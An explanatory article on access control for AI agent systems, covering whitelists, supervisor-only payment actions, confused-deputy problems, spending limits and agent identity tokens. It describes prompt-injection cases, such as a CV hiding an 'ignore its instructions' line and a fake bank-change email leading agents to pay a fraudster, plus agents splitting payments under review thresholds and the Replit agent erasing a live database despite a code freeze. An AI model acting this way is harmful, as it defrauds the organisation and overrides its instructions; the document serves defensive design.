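# Agent Whitelists and Supervisor-Only Actions: Access Control for Systems of AI Agents

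## The design and the security ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software runs the function named in it, which might search a mailbox, edit a database record or send money. An organisation that runs several agents has to decide what each one may do. One way is to keep two lists. The whitelist (or allowlist) holds the identity of every agent that may act at all. A second, shorter list holds the supervisor agents, which alone may submit high-impact actions. These are calls whose effects are costly, reach outside the organisation or are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions. All other agents on the whitelist are workers, which use ordinary tools freely but must ask a supervisor for a high-impact action.

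A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. A mail agent reads the accounts inbox and picks out invoices. A bookkeeping agent matches each invoice against the purchase records and drafts a payment. A payments supervisor reads the draft and, if it finds nothing wrong, calls the payment tool, which moves the money. A gateway sits between the agents and the tools. It is ordinary software with no language model, and it checks every call against the company's policy. Security texts call such a component a policy enforcement point.

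### The rule

Write *W* for the whitelist, *S* for the supervisor list (every member of *S* is also in *W*) and *H* for the set of high-impact calls. The gateway permits caller *c* to make call *x* exactly when

$$\text{auth}(c) \;\land\; c \in W \;\land\; (x \notin H \;\lor\; c \in S)$$

auth(*c*) means that the caller has proved its identity, normally cryptographically. The caller must be authenticated and on the whitelist, and must also be a supervisor if the call is high-impact.

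Suppose the payments supervisor calls the payment tool to send 4,200 euros to a paper supplier. The gateway confirms the supervisor's identity and checks that it is in *W*. Because payments are in *H*, the gateway also checks that the supervisor is in *S*, then allows the call. Now suppose the bookkeeping agent makes the same call itself, with the same amount and account number. The agent passes the identity check and is in *W*, but the gateway refuses the call because payments are in *H* and the agent is not in *S*. Neither decision depends on whether the invoice was genuine.

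*H* contains calls, which are tools together with their arguments, so the company could reserve payments above 500 euros for the supervisor and leave smaller ones to the workers. Every agent in *W* may make every ordinary call, so the formula allows the mail agent to draft payments itself. To prevent this, a company could also give each agent its own list of tools.

### What the design inherits

Both lists are access control lists, which Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined as lists of the principals authorised to use an object. A principal is a person or program that receives permissions and is accountable for their use. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around the object, with a door and a guard who compares something the guard knows with something the visitor holds. They also described an alternative, the capability, an unforgeable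 ticket that names an object and is enough to prove the right to use it, so the guard needs no list of names.

The same paper set out design principles that security engineers still cite, and the whitelist follows several of them. One is that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything the designer forgot stays forbidden. Mistakes are also easier to notice in a list of permitted callers, because they usually end in a refusal, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden callers lets the wrong one in and can go unseen for years. Another principle, least privilege, is that each program should have only the rights its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. If money goes missing, for example, the company has one agent to investigate instead of three.

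Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision, since the caller's rights may have changed. For the company, this means that the payment tool must accept calls only from the gateway. An instruction in the bookkeeping agent's prompt never to pay anyone does not count as a check. As Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a prompt is not an enforcement point, because something independent of the model has to be able to block the actions the model proposes.

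Separation of duties, the rule that no principal may both propose and approve a sensitive action, comes from accounting. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their account of commercial computer security in 1987. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice and another authorises the payment, so people would have to collude to make a false payment. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related principle, in which a lock needs two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

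The formula above does not enforce separation of duties, although people tend to assume that a supervisor list does. A payments supervisor that makes a payment without a draft satisfies every term, because the rule restricts who may submit the call but not who may propose it. To require two participants, the company would have to record the proposer of each payment and add the condition that the proposer and the caller differ.

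The closest precedent for the split between workers and supervisor is a change to OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote machines. The OpenSSH server used to need superuser rights, the unlimited powers of a Unix administrator, for as long as a session lasted, so a programming error in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into two processes. A large process without special rights handles all the network traffic. When it needs something that takes special rights, such as checking a password, it sends a request to a small privileged process, the monitor, which validates the request, does the work and returns the result.

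Much of the safety comes from limiting what the large process can request. Each request contains a length and an 8-bit type number, which the monitor looks up in a fixed table. At the start of a login, the table allows two requests, both steps in agreeing on encryption keys. After the key exchange, the only valid request is to look up the user's name. Authentication requests become valid only after that lookup. Some requests work only once per session, and an invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The monitor also returns results instead of secrets, so the large process can obtain a signature without receiving the signing key.

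Provos and colleagues counted that 67.7 percent of the source code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights after the split, and that the monitor was 900 lines long. They roughly estimated that about two thirds of future bugs would therefore no longer lead to a takeover, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are better evidence. The split would have stopped a remote attacker from taking over the machine through either an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets or a flaw in an outside compression library. It also limited the damage from bugs that nobody knew about when it was written.

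### The confused deputy

Splitting a program in this way limits what an attacker gains by taking over the unprivileged part. It offers less protection when the privileged part works correctly but acts for the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes that failure with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the right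 to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No component malfunctioned. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the license and the user who had started it. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. It could not reject all names in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, which works like a ticket for a file. If the user has to hand over a ticket for the output file, and not just its name, then a user who may not write to the billing file has no ticket to give.

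Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem. They fail because the compiler was already on the list. In the company's terms, it was authenticated, whitelisted and entitled to write in SYSX, so every check on the caller correctly passed.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the idea a formal definition. Let Priv(*p*) be the set of privileges of principal *p*, each a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and the resource it acts on. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* and a deputy *D* satisfy

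$$(o,r) \notin \text{Priv}(U), \qquad (o,r) \in \text{Priv}(D),$$

*U* sends *D* a request, and *D* performs (*o*, *r*) as a result. At Tymshare, *U* was the customer, *D* was the compiler, and (*o*, *r*) was the write to the billing file.

Read strictly, this definition applies to every payment the company makes, because the bookkeeping agent has no right to pay but sends a draft to the supervisor, which has that right and pays. The design avoids this problem if Priv covers the operations that a principal is entitled to cause as well as those it performs directly, as Gallo says it may. The bookkeeping agent is entitled to cause the payment of a genuine invoice, but a stranger who mails in a fake one has no such entitlement. OpenSSH's table of valid requests records this kind of entitlement, since it lists what the unprivileged process may cause the monitor to do. Neither the whitelist nor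 the supervisor list records such entitlements.

### A supervisor that reads

Hardy's customer had to go through a proper parameter of the compiler, but a misleading request can reach a language model in any text it reads. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. People call this variety indirect because the candidate has no direct access to the system.

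Prompt injection is possible because a program appends data to a developer's prompt, and the model computes its answer from the combined text. Databases had a similar problem, which engineers solved with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never runs data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they predict each token (roughly a word fragment) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

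The company's design therefore keeps OpenSSH's structure but loses much of what made it safe. OpenSSH's monitor is a few hundred lines of code that a person can audit, and it identifies requests by an 8-bit number. The payments supervisor is a language model, quite possibly the same one that runs the workers, and it accepts paragraphs of English. Unlike the monitor, it has no table of valid requests and doesn't shut down when a request is malformed. Surapani and colleagues list three ways in which the confused deputy problem among agents differs from the operating-system case: the decision is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, the chain of authority runs through many people and programs, and the hostile request arrives as content inside a document or an email.

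Their worked example is close to the company's case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. At the company, the email might say that the paper supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new account. The mail agent copies both claims into its summary, and the bookkeeping agent adds the new account number and a note about the approval to the draft. The supervisor receives the note from a whitelisted agent, and nothing shows that the claim of approval came from a stranger.

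David C passes on a simple remedy from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to drop a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes. A supplier cannot order payments from the company's account, so a supervisor that has read the supplier's words should not be able to either. Applied strictly, this would bar a supervisor from ordering payments once it has read an invoice or a draft that quotes one.

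In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) relax a restriction in earlier designs. Those designs applied OpenSSH's split to language models, with a privileged agent that chooses actions and a quarantined agent that reads untrusted material, and let no content pass from the second to the first. This is safe but often useless, because an agent that repairs software, for example, cannot fix a bug if it may not learn anything from the bug report. Jacob and colleagues let four kinds of data cross: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed set that the designer has vetted. None of these types has room for an instruction. The researchers also keep lists of values short, so that an attacker cannot spell out a message in numbers. Their shopping agent, for instance, never sees a customer review.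 It gets two whole numbers per review, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is.

Under this scheme the company's supervisor would receive an amount, a supplier chosen from the approved list and a yes or no on whether the invoice matches an order. The sentence about the new bank account would not reach the supervisor, because there is no field for it. A false amount would still get through, because 42,000 is as valid a number as 4,200. Jacob and colleagues do not try to defend against attacks that only feed the model wrong facts. The supervisor would also lose much of the evidence it might have used to spot fraud, such as an odd tone in the email or an explanation that makes no sense.

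Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much the split achieves when free text may still cross it. They used attacks from a public Microsoft challenge in which people wrote emails meant to trick a mail assistant into sending unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks, 649 worked on a single agent running gpt-5-mini. They then divided the job between a reader, which saw the emails and could only store a summary, and an actor, which saw only the summary and could send mail.

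| Set-up | Successful attacks, of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent with a fixed summary format | 92 |
| Reader and actor, free-text summary | 2 |
| Reader and actor, fixed summary format | 0 |

All 649 attacks succeeded against the single agent because they were selected for having beaten it. Cheng and Tsao report no second run to show how many would have failed by chance, but luck is an unlikely explanation for a fall from 649 to 2. The more important result is that injected content appeared in 63.7 percent of the summaries in the strictest set-up, where a filter flagged suspect summaries but let them through so that they could be measured. Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural, which is true for the reader agent because it has no mail tool and so cannot send mail. The actor does have the tool, and attackers' material often reached it in diluted form, so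 only the model's behaviour kept it from acting. The attacks were also written to beat one agent. Nobody in the experiment tried the harder test of deliberately misleading a supervisor, with an email written to survive a summary and then persuade the actor.

### Who is calling, what it may do, and whose wish it serves

An attack on the company's payments can succeed even when every identity is genuine and every action is permitted. It helps to ask separately who is calling, what that caller may do, and whose wishes the call carries out.

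Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Surapani and colleagues stress the difference because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. In the company's rule, auth(*c*) checks identity and *W*, *H* and *S* determine permission, but no term checks whose wishes the call carries out.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to define the missing part in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's request *q*, let *T<sub>q</sub>* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. Any action outside *T<sub>q</sub>* is a privilege escalation, whatever rights the agent holds. If the finance director asks the agents to pay this month's genuine invoices, a payment to a fraudster lies outside *T<sub>q</sub>* even though the supervisor is in *S*. Messages between agents also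 count as actions, so the escalation begins when the mail agent passes along the fraudster's request, before any money moves. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T<sub>q</sub>* is often unknown in advance, so a gateway cannot look it up as it would a name on a list.

Better credentials do not solve this problem because they establish "who acts, not which causal chain produced this request", in Gallo's words. For example, the payments supervisor might submit two payments of 4,200 euros to the same account, one because the finance director asked for it and the other because of a request in an email. The caller *c* and the call *x* are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on *c* and *x* has to permit both or refuse both.

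## Deciding which actions need a supervisor

The company decides which payments and other calls a supervisor has to examine when it writes *H*, the set of high-impact calls.

### The criteria

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions at a bank into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard each action is to reverse. Reading and calculating come first, followed by drafts and recommendations, which a person can discard. Entries in internal records are reversible, messages to customers are hard to take back, and a released wire transfer is irreversible. Changes to permissions and the creation of further agents come last, and the paper calls these actions amplifying because they extend what agents can do next.

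Other lists are similar. Surapani and colleagues want a person to reapprove external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* require exact human approval for emails, grades and deployments, and either two people or an emergency procedure for deleting data.

Reversibility alone misclassifies some actions. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of data separately, but they give reading no reversibility grade and leave data theft outside their scope. A company cannot take back a customer file once an agent has sent it out, so access to secrets needs its own rule. Reversibility also understates the risk of changing a supplier's bank details. The change is internal, costs nothing and takes seconds to undo, yet every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account, including payments that a supervisor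 has checked against the record.

The company therefore asks five things about a call: whether anyone can undo it, whether its effects leave the organisation, how much money is at stake, whether it gives access to secrets, and whether it changes who may do what. The answers might produce these tiers:

| Tier | Calls at the company | Who may submit them |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the inbox; look up a purchase record | Any agent on the whitelist |
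| Internal and reversible | Draft a payment; label an invoice | Any agent on the whitelist |
| External, small and capped | Pay an approved supplier less than the threshold; send a fixed-text receipt | Workers, up to a cumulative limit |
| High-impact | Make a larger payment; pay a new supplier; change bank details; delete records; email outsiders in free text; use a stored password | Supervisors only |
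| Control of the system | Edit either list of agents; raise a limit; create an agent | People only |

The last row stops agents from changing the lists, since an agent that could add itself to *S* would pass every later check. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, likewise requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. People can also have authority above the supervisor for the largest sums. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice itself, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs two human approvers.

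### Tool, arguments or outcome

The simplest way to write *H* is as a list of tool names, which works when each tool does one thing. It fails for a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the agent types, because one command can print a text file and another can erase a disk. Putting the shell in *H* means a supervisor has to review every file listing, while leaving it out lets any worker erase the disk. Browsers raise the same difficulty. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts a tool for sending cryptocurrency, which has a clear risk profile, with a browser, which can download either a file the job needs or malware.

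A rule can instead depend on both the tool and its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a page of AWS documentation, gives a gateway rule that lets a user named John issue refunds only when the amount is under $500. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also assigns risk tiers to calls instead of tools, so a narrow read can be in the lowest tier while a bulk export through the same tool is in a higher one.

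Such rules need typed fields. Suppose the payment tool accepted one line of text, such as "settle what we owe the paper supplier". The gateway would have no amount to compare with a threshold, and another program would work out the amount after the check. With typed fields, the agent must supply a whole number of cents, a currency from a fixed list and the identifier of an approved supplier. Surapani and colleagues also advise developers to set bounds on arguments and convert them to one standard form before the check, so that two spellings of the same file path get the same decision.

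A shell command's type is just a string of characters, which rules out almost nothing. A filter that blocks the deletion command *rm* will still allow a short Python script that deletes the same files. It is safer to replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that reads files from a single folder.

The gateway also has to get the values it uses to decide an action's tier from somewhere other than the agent it restrains. If the bookkeeping agent records whether a supplier is new, it chooses its own tier. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions. An application starts with four. One component corrects an address, another merges a duplicate claim and a third judges a discrepancy immaterial. Each component stays within its remit, but the final check counts only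 one exception and does not escalate the application. Kurady and colleagues conclude that the check has to trace the count back to the original evidence.

The same caution applies to whatever assigns the tiers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises deployers to classify risk with fixed logic, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request could be manipulated into giving a low rating. *Do I Need the Cloud?* treats a tool's labels about itself as untrusted hints.

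Even a call's exact arguments may not show what it will do. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit erased the company SaaStr's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. According to UT Austin, the agent had been told repeatedly to freeze the code, and it ran the command *npm run db:push*, which mentions neither deletion nor the live database. A rule about outcomes would forbid workers to delete live records by any command. Similarly, a rule that no more than $1,000 may leave the account without a supervisor covers the payment tool, a script and the bank's website, so an agent gains nothing by trying another route after a refusal.

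Outcome rules are the hardest to enforce, because software has to work out a call's effect before it happens. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that attempt this. One translates each operation of an application into the permissions it requires, another intercepts a browser's web requests, and another identifies the exact object a call will reach and checks again at the moment of use. These systems depend on modeling the application accurately or on intercepting every route an agent could take. It is often better to enforce such a rule in the database or at the bank. For example, Replit's agent could not have erased live data if its credential had given it access only to a test copy.

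The company can use all three forms. It can bar by name the tool that edits permissions, set payment tiers based on the tool call's arguments, and ask its bank to cap how much money leaves the account.

### Splitting a payment

Suppose the company pays American suppliers from a dollar account, and any payment of $1,000 or more needs a supervisor's approval. The bookkeeping agent makes ten payments of $900. Each is below the threshold, so the gateway allows all ten, and the agent sends $9,000 without review. Lowering the threshold barely helps. If it were $100, the agent could send as much in 91 payments of $99, since a program can easily make a number of payments that a person would find tedious.

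An honest agent can produce the same sequence by paying ten real invoices for $900. Kurady and colleagues call this a cumulative sum violation. In their example, an agent makes three $90 purchases, each within a $100 cap, and breaks a $250 daily limit that no component was tracking. They cite the rules on structuring, under which a series of related transactions is an offence even though no single transaction is. The AWS refund rule has the same weakness. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, such a rule can use only the current call's input as context, so it has no running total and would allow any number of $499 refunds.

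The remedy is for the gateway to keep the total. Let *a* be the new payment, θ the supervisor threshold, *P* the sum that workers have already paid without review in the period, *R* the payments that the gateway has allowed but the bank has not completed, and *L* the limit for the period. A worker may pay when

$$a < \theta \;\land\; P + R + a \le L$$

If *L* is $2,500 a day, the first two payments bring the total to $1,800. The third would bring the total to $2,700, so that payment goes to a supervisor.

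*R* matters when requests arrive together. If ten arrive at once and the gateway compares each with a completed total of zero, all ten pass, even if their sum exceeds the limit. *AESP* therefore counts outstanding reservations in its totals, which cover rolling days, weeks and months. The weekly and monthly totals catch spending that stays within the daily limit, since two payments of $900 a day add up to $9,000 in five days. Rolling periods close a smaller gap, since a limit that resets at midnight allows $1,800 just before and another $1,800 just after.

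A cumulative limit caps the loss but does not prevent it. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that may spend $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. That agent can waste up to $25,000 a month without further approval, so whoever sets the limit should be willing to lose that much.

The effect of a spending limit also depends on whose payments the gateway adds up. Three workers with separate daily limits of $2,500 can together move $7,500 a day. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes the general case, in which an agent divides a forbidden goal among itself and its sub-agents, and a check without memory allows every piece. Limits per supplier fail similarly if one fraudster uses ten names. A limit on the paying account avoids both problems, but one busy worker can then use up the allowance, and everyone else's payments go to the supervisor.

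Surapani and colleagues say the two main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents are enforcement at the moment of the call and aggregation bounds, their term for limits on the combined effect of permitted actions. They compared ten families of mechanism with seven requirements. Eight families offered nothing for aggregation bounds and two offered a partial answer, while every other requirement had at least one family with substantial coverage.

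An assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts can work out relationships that no single source reveals. Payments are easier to control because a gateway can add them up. It can't do that with what an agent has learned, or with a sequence of different kinds of action. For example, an ordinary $900 payment is more worrying after a change of bank details, even though the total is the same. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if the restrictions are adequate and the system decides on requests one at a time.

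### Tools that nobody has listed

The company's original rule has a hole: a tool that nobody has classified is not in *H*, so it counts as ordinary. The company refuses unknown agents but admits unknown actions, and so for actions it relies on the kind of exclusion list that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. The repair is a second set, *O*, of ordinary calls:

$$\text{auth}(c) \;\land\; c \in W \;\land\; \big(x \in O \;\lor\; (x \in H \land c \in S)\big)$$

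The gateway now refuses a call that is in neither set, even from a supervisor. AWS's gateway also refuses a request that matches no policy, and its rules that forbid a call override any that permit it. *AESP* approves an action if any of an agent's policies permits it, so a spending limit in one policy does not stop a payment that another policy allows.

Default refusal matters more as tools multiply. Stein collected public tools for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools. Their number rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read, tools that reason and tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Acting tools made up 36 percent of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Tools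 come in bundles called servers, and the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads only roughly measure how much tools are used. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. The rise in action-taking tools' share is still fairly certain, because that share also rose among tools from registered companies, from 21 to 71 percent.

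The company has to classify only the tools that its agents can reach, but the operator of an outside server can add a tool or rewrite a tool's description without the company's involvement. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend requiring new approval when someone adds a tool or changes its schema. Under default refusal, a new payment tool stays unusable until somebody puts it in a tier, whereas under the original rule the mail agent could have called it as soon as it was added.

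### How long the list should be

Putting almost every action in *H* is cautious, but each entry has drawbacks. Payments wait while the supervisor works, and frequent routine approvals make reviewers less careful and tempt people to grant standing approvals. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, but warns that blanket approvals remove oversight from a whole class of operations. A long list also concentrates power in the supervisor, which needs working access to everything on it.

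A list that is too short is harder to notice than one that is too long. People complain about needless reviews, but they may discover a missing entry only after a loss, as at SaaStr, where nobody saw the command before it ran.

One way to decide whether an action needs a supervisor is to compare what a review saves with what it costs. If *p* is the probability that a call is wrong, ℓ the loss if it is, and *d* the probability that the supervisor catches it, a review saves *p*ℓ*d* on average. Suppose one payment in 100 is wrong and the supervisor catches half of those. Reviewing a $900 payment then saves $4.50 on average, and reviewing a $50,000 payment saves $250. Routine approvals lower *d*, so requiring review for actions that don't need it makes the other reviews less valuable.

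*Do I Need the Cloud?* is one of the few papers to measure how much it helps to select carefully which actions go to a supervisor. In its test of 52 tasks, a small language model proposed tool calls, and a system called StepGate passed some of them to a larger model based on their estimated chance of failure and their risk tier.

| Calls passed to the larger model | Wrong risky actions | Tasks completed |
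|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 67.3% |
| 30.8%, at random | 11.2% | 74.7% |
| 30.8%, chosen by StepGate | 3.8% | 82.7% |
| All | 3.8% | 92.3% |

Passing every action to the larger model completed more tasks than passing up a well-chosen third, but it prevented no more risky errors. These numbers are small, since the 3.8 percent error rate represents two wrong actions. The larger model also chose the action itself instead of judging a request. Removing the risk tier while handing over the same share of actions added only one wrong action, which raised the error rate to 5.8 percent.

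The company can use its own records to decide which actions to remove from the supervisor-only list, but collecting enough of them takes time. If a supervisor has approved 300 small payments and none turned out to be wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because the usual 95 percent upper bound is three divided by the number of cases. That bound also assumes that future payments will resemble past ones, which they won't once an attacker learns which payments go unreviewed.

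## Proving which agent is making a call

Every version of the company's rule begins with auth(*c*), the condition that the caller has proved its identity. Both lists depend on this condition, because a program that can pass as the payments supervisor can do everything the supervisor list permits. Agents' methods of identifying themselves differ mainly in what an impostor has to obtain.

### Names, keys and signed tokens

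The weakest form of identification is a name in a message. A request under the Model Context Protocol can include the caller's name and version in a field called *clientInfo*. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender fills in this field and the protocol does not verify it, so software should not rely on it for security decisions. If the company's gateway relied on it, the bookkeeping agent could get a supervisor's access by sending a supervisor's name. The field is still useful for logs and debugging.

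An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer, whose software attaches it to every request. A good key is practically impossible to guess, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post for NIST, the US standards agency, that such keys do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can also leak keys, because prompt injection can make a model copy a key it has seen into an outgoing email. A key also tends to give its holder access to the whole service, with no finer limits.

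A signed token carries more information and is much harder to forge. Under OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to a service, a program called an authorization server checks who is asking and issues a token. The token is typically a short record that the server digitally signs with a private key only it has. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed. To get a fake token accepted, an attacker therefore needs the server's private key or a way to trick the server into issuing the token.

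A token for one of the company's payments might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the gateway does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | Picks the public key for the signature check |
| Audience | The payments gateway | Refuses tokens meant for other services |
| Subject | The finance director | Checks whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The payments supervisor | Looks the agent up in *W* and *S* |
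| Expiry | An hour after issue | Refuses the token after that time |

The actor field matters most for a whitelist because it identifies the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. If the company's token named only the finance director, the gateway would have no agent to look up, and the log would attribute every payment to the director. The paper recommends tokens that show the agent acting on the user's behalf. Issuing one requires separate checks of the agent's software and the user, who must also have agreed to delegate the permission.

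The signature proves that the authorization server recorded this delegation, but not that the program presenting the token is the payments supervisor. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, including an attacker who has copied one.

### How SPIFFE identifies a running program

Before the authorization server issues a token to the payments supervisor, it must verify that the request came from the supervisor. The company can use a workload identity for this, which is a short-lived cryptographic identity that a program receives after checks on where and how it is running. This avoids giving each agent a stored password, which an attacker could steal.

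SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it contains no language model.) An administrator first writes a registration entry, which links a name, such as "payments/supervisor", to the properties that a program must have to receive it. These might be the operating-system account it runs under, its location on disk or the container it runs in. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* then describes the following process:

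1. The helper starts and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends an identity document that Amazon supplies to that machine, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it.
2. The server gives the helper its own certificate, along with the registration entries that apply to that machine.
3. For each entry, the helper generates a private key and asks the server for a certificate. The server signs the certificate, and the helper stores it.
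4. The payments supervisor starts and asks the helper for its identity. It presents no password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
6. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the certificate and key for that name.

The helper also renews each certificate before it expires, without any action by the program. Certificates last one hour by default, according to Encryption Consulting, a security company.

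Copying a string is no longer enough to impersonate an agent. An impostor has to run its own code in a place that matches the entry, take over the SPIRE server, or take control of the machine, which lets it control the answers the helper gets in step 5. A thief who copies a certificate together with its private key can use them only until the certificate expires.

The properties in the entry determine how hard it is to run code that matches it. Suppose the company runs all three agents under one operating-system account and lists only that account in the supervisor's entry. The mail agent's process then matches too, and the helper will give it the supervisor's certificate on request. The cryptography still works, but SPIRE can't use that entry to distinguish the two programs. Each agent needs its own account or container to get a distinct workload identity.

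### Following a stolen token

Suppose the supervisor's software logs a failed request, including its token, and an attacker who can read the log copies the token 40 minutes before it expires. If it is a bearer token, the gateway will allow the attacker's $40,000 transfer, because the token has a valid signature, the right audience and an actor on the supervisor list.

A bound token closes this route. When the authorization server issues it, the server writes into the token a fingerprint *h* of something tied to the supervisor's private key. The gateway accepts the token only if the caller proves that it holds the private key that goes with its certificate or public key *K*, and if

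$$\text{SHA-256}(K) = h$$

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short string, and nobody knows how to find a second input that gives the same string. OAuth has two common ways to do the binding.

RFC 8705, published in 2020, uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and ordinarily only the server shows a certificate. In mutual TLS the client shows one as well and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. *K* is the client's certificate, which could be the one from SPIRE. If the attacker connects with the stolen token and no certificate, the gateway has nothing to compare with *h* and refuses the call. It also refuses if the attacker presents their own certificate, because the fingerprint differs from *h*. The attacker could present a copy of the supervisor's certificate, which is not secret, but cannot produce the signature that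 goes with it, so the connection fails before the gateway reads the token.

RFC 9449, published in 2023, defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works without client certificates and so helps when another machine handles the encrypted connection before the request reaches the gateway. The supervisor generates a key pair with public key *K*. With each request, it sends a proof signed with the private key, containing the request's method and address, the time, a number it has not used before and a fingerprint of the token. The attacker can't make a valid proof without the private key. An old proof from the same log also fails if the gateway rejects stale proofs and reused numbers.

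Both methods have gaps that matter for payments. A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, which normally contains the amount and the payee. Someone who intercepts a request before it reaches the gateway could keep the proof and change the amount, so the company still needs encryption along the whole route. With mutual TLS, the fingerprint covers the whole certificate, so a token stops working when SPIRE replaces the certificate, and the supervisor has to fetch a new token. When certificates last an hour, this is a small nuisance for a payment that takes seconds, but a token held overnight for an approval will stop working before it can be used.

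Binding also does not protect against an attacker who can run code inside the supervisor's process, because that code can obtain signatures made with the supervisor's key.

### What counts as the same agent

A whitelist entry has to refer to something that persists from one call to the next, and with agents it isn't obvious what that should be. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the identity of a trained model from that of a configured agent, with its prompt and tools, and from that of a running process. They treat authority delegated by a person as a further kind, which any of these can carry. For the company, the practical choice is between four kinds of entry:

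| The entry names | Who may act | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Every copy of the vendor's payments agent | When the company drops the product |
| A role | Any process the company runs as payments supervisor | When the company closes the role |
| A running instance | One process on one machine | When that process stops |
| A task | The agent paying November's invoices, for that job only | When the job is done |

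An entry for a product covers every copy of that product. If an employee in sales installs the same payments agent on a laptop, that copy has the product's identity and is therefore a supervisor. The gateway can limit the damage by also checking the subject of the token, which in this case is the sales employee, who has no right to pay suppliers.

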